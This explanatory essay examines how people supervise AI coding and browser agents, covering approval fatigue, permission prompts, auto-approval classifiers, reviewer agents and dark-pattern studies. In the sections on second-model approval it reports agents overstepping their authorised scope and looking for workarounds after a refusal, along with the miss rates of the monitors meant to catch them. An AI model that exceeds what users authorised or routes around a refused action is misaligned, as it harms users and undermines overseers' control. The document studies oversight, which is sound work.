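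Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent, users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Users changed the requirements midway in only 5 percent, which is one of the situations that interruption benchmarks simulate. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or corrections in about 3 percent of their turns.

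The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked supervising an agent had probably stopped using it before reaching that many. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that some of the change may come from the product's settings, since every user at the time started with manual approval.

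Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product improved during those months, so this doesn't show that intervening less is better. But it does suggest that frequent interruptions aren't a reliable sign of good supervision.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, warns against relying on any one behavioural sign, because a user who says little may have specified the task well and one who keeps sending corrections may be doing so automatically. The February figures therefore show only that experienced users supervise differently. To show that they supervise better, Anthropic would need to report how many of the agent's mistakes users caught, and to count interruptions per action instead of per turn. The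 Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10 percent of turns.

The agent starts many of the handovers itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and in 11 percent of cases it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that these stops may not have come at the right moments. They may also be rarer now, because auto mode, the new default, nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request or other instructions call for them.

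### Who decides what

The June study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

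The agent did more between prompts when it also did the planning. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions.

Approval prompts fit this division of labour poorly. A prompt usually concerns a single command, which is an execution decision, and users have already left most of those to the agent. Someone who can say exactly what a report should contain may have no opinion on whether the agent should run a particular script. Yet execution decisions can do the most damage, for example when the agent deletes the wrong files.

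In the same study, the outcomes of sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing, are better evidence on supervision than the interruption rates. Experts reached a verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices' troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

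These comparisons allow for differences in the type and value of the work, but they are partly circular. The classifier rated users as experts partly on whether they tended to correct Claude rather than the reverse, so it was more likely to count a session as an expert's if the user had rescued the agent. It seems reasonable that people who understand a task recover from problems more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

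### Approval fatigue

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reader would also accept most requests if most of them were harmless. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it gets.

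People's reports of their own habits are more convincing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants how they dealt with permission prompts. Only three read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Salerno and colleagues concluded from their interviews and survey that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that widens an agent's permissions because its user always clicks yes could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

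Careful reading of approval prompts is hard to keep up when few of them need to be refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer agent rejected seven. A person who agreed with the reviewer would have to read about a hundred prompts for each one she refused. This resembles the uneventful monitoring that puts pilots and drivers out of the loop.

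Tired users can also remove the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had told Codex to allow every command beginning with the word "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule permits almost anything. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. More careful rules can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Janus, a system that turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

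*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports had both problems. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, accepts whatever that script contains. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

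One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduces approval prompts by 84 percent. This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. A setting that approves a whole session in advance is easier to use, but the user must decide before she knows what the agent will try.

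Another approach is to reuse the user's consent more precisely. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that allows an action without a new prompt only if it falls within a boundary the user has already accepted. In the test, ConLeash approved 41.9 percent of the agent's actions this way. Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred it to the ordinary prompts, and participants also rated their consent as better informed. These results are encouraging, but people tend to rate a researcher's new tool generously after trying it for an hour, and the test was too small to show whether they would still read the prompts after a month.

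### When a second model approves

Auto mode replaces the person who approves actions with a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic instructed the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it would help with the user's goal.

| What the user wrote | What the agent wants to do | Why the classifier should block it |
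|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete a whole group of branches from the shared repository | The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and she may have meant only the copies on her own computer |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the running job whose name is the closest match | She did not name that job, and it may belong to someone else |
| "Can we fix this?" | Make a risky change | She asked a question and did not give an instruction |

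The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. If it read those too, the agent could influence the decision by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. In Anthropic's tests, a version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't access their requests.

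Two steps keep false alarms down. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and the second from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. The second step makes the classifier far less annoying to use, but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions it misses.

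The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine of them were misses, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has also changed the default model behind the classifier since publishing these results, so the current rate may be higher or lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. The traveller's booking agent carried the same risk when she switched flights.

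Anthropic tightened the rule for approvals in its later documentation. A message such as "you can force-push", which means overwriting a branch's history, no longer counts as approval unless the user also names the branch. Each approval normally covers a single action. This makes consent clearer, but users must again do some of the work that auto mode was supposed to save them.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. That comparison is fair, but most users are probably between those extremes, and nobody has published the share of these cases that a tired user would miss. The 52 cases can't be used to estimate it because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught some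 of them.

The case for making auto mode the default depends on that missing figure. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants would let a model approve actions only for low-stakes tasks, and another would not use such a mode at all. A default would also apply to people who have never considered whether they want a model to approve actions.

OpenAI's reviewer agent does a similar job. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3 percent of the test cases in which an agent had overreached. This figure and the 83 percent for Anthropic's classifier don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI generated its cases artificially and Anthropic used real ones. Both figures come from the companies that sell the products.

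After a refusal, both products normally let the agent look for another way to do the task. In OpenAI's sample of seven cases, the agent found an alternative in four and stopped to ask the user in three. An alternative can be safer, or it can produce the same result by another route. Salerno and colleagues heard from several practitioners whose agents had done more than asked while staying within the permitted folder. Claude Code limits workarounds by returning to ordinary approval prompts after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The person who then takes control has seen few prompts and may not know what the agent has been trying to do.

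Overreach can also affect whether a company releases a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

### Watching a browser agent

People can often watch a browser agent work on the screen, which seems easier than judging a command. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise such agents. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they did not intend. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. In this simulated supervision, participants watched a recording, letting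 it play to approve the agent's actions and skipping it to object.

The paper's detailed results show that people avoided the dark pattern more often with supervision on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and less often on two, although its text reports that supervision helped on 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so small differences are weak evidence.

When Operator worked without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The table shows how people did on those five.

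| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option is already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing wording hides what a box means | 45% | 82% |
| The site presses for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| The site disguises an important detail | 20% | 33% |
| Registration looks compulsory but is not | 40% | 25% |

These were also the five tasks on which supervising participants did worst. On every other task, more than 90 percent of them avoided the dark pattern. An agent that stops to ask at the right moment can still get a poor decision, because the person may not see the problem either. For example, the agent might ask her to confirm creating an account without saying that she could continue without one.

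Part of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Leaving a deceptive website avoided its dark pattern, but a user who leaves still has to do the task some other way.

Watching also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of cases when they supervised and 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones", one said. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Participants watched a recording, whereas in a live session they could have asked the agent or taken over, so supervision may be less difficult than these results suggest. But they also knew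 they were in a study and had nothing else to do, which may have made supervising easier than usual.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed the controls in 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require.

| Feature | What it gives the user |
|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A record she can follow live or read afterwards |
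| Interruption and takeover | A way to stop the agent, and in some systems to do a step herself |
| Watch mode | Required supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also collects less information |
| Custom rules | Her own conditions for when the agent must ask |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored about her |
| A visible sandbox | Evidence that the agent is working inside its limits, and that the limits still hold |

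Developers already have commercial reasons to provide several of these features, because they make a product easier to use. Feng and colleagues want regulation to concentrate on features that lack such incentives. For example, many systems show that the agent is in a sandbox, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure. Feng and colleagues also caution that requiring someone to watch doesn't guarantee that the person pays attention, as Tang and colleagues observed.

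Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because these would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but the evidence on fatigue supports it on this point. Regulators could still require every agent to have a working stop button and a way for people to take over, because the evidence doesn't count against those controls.
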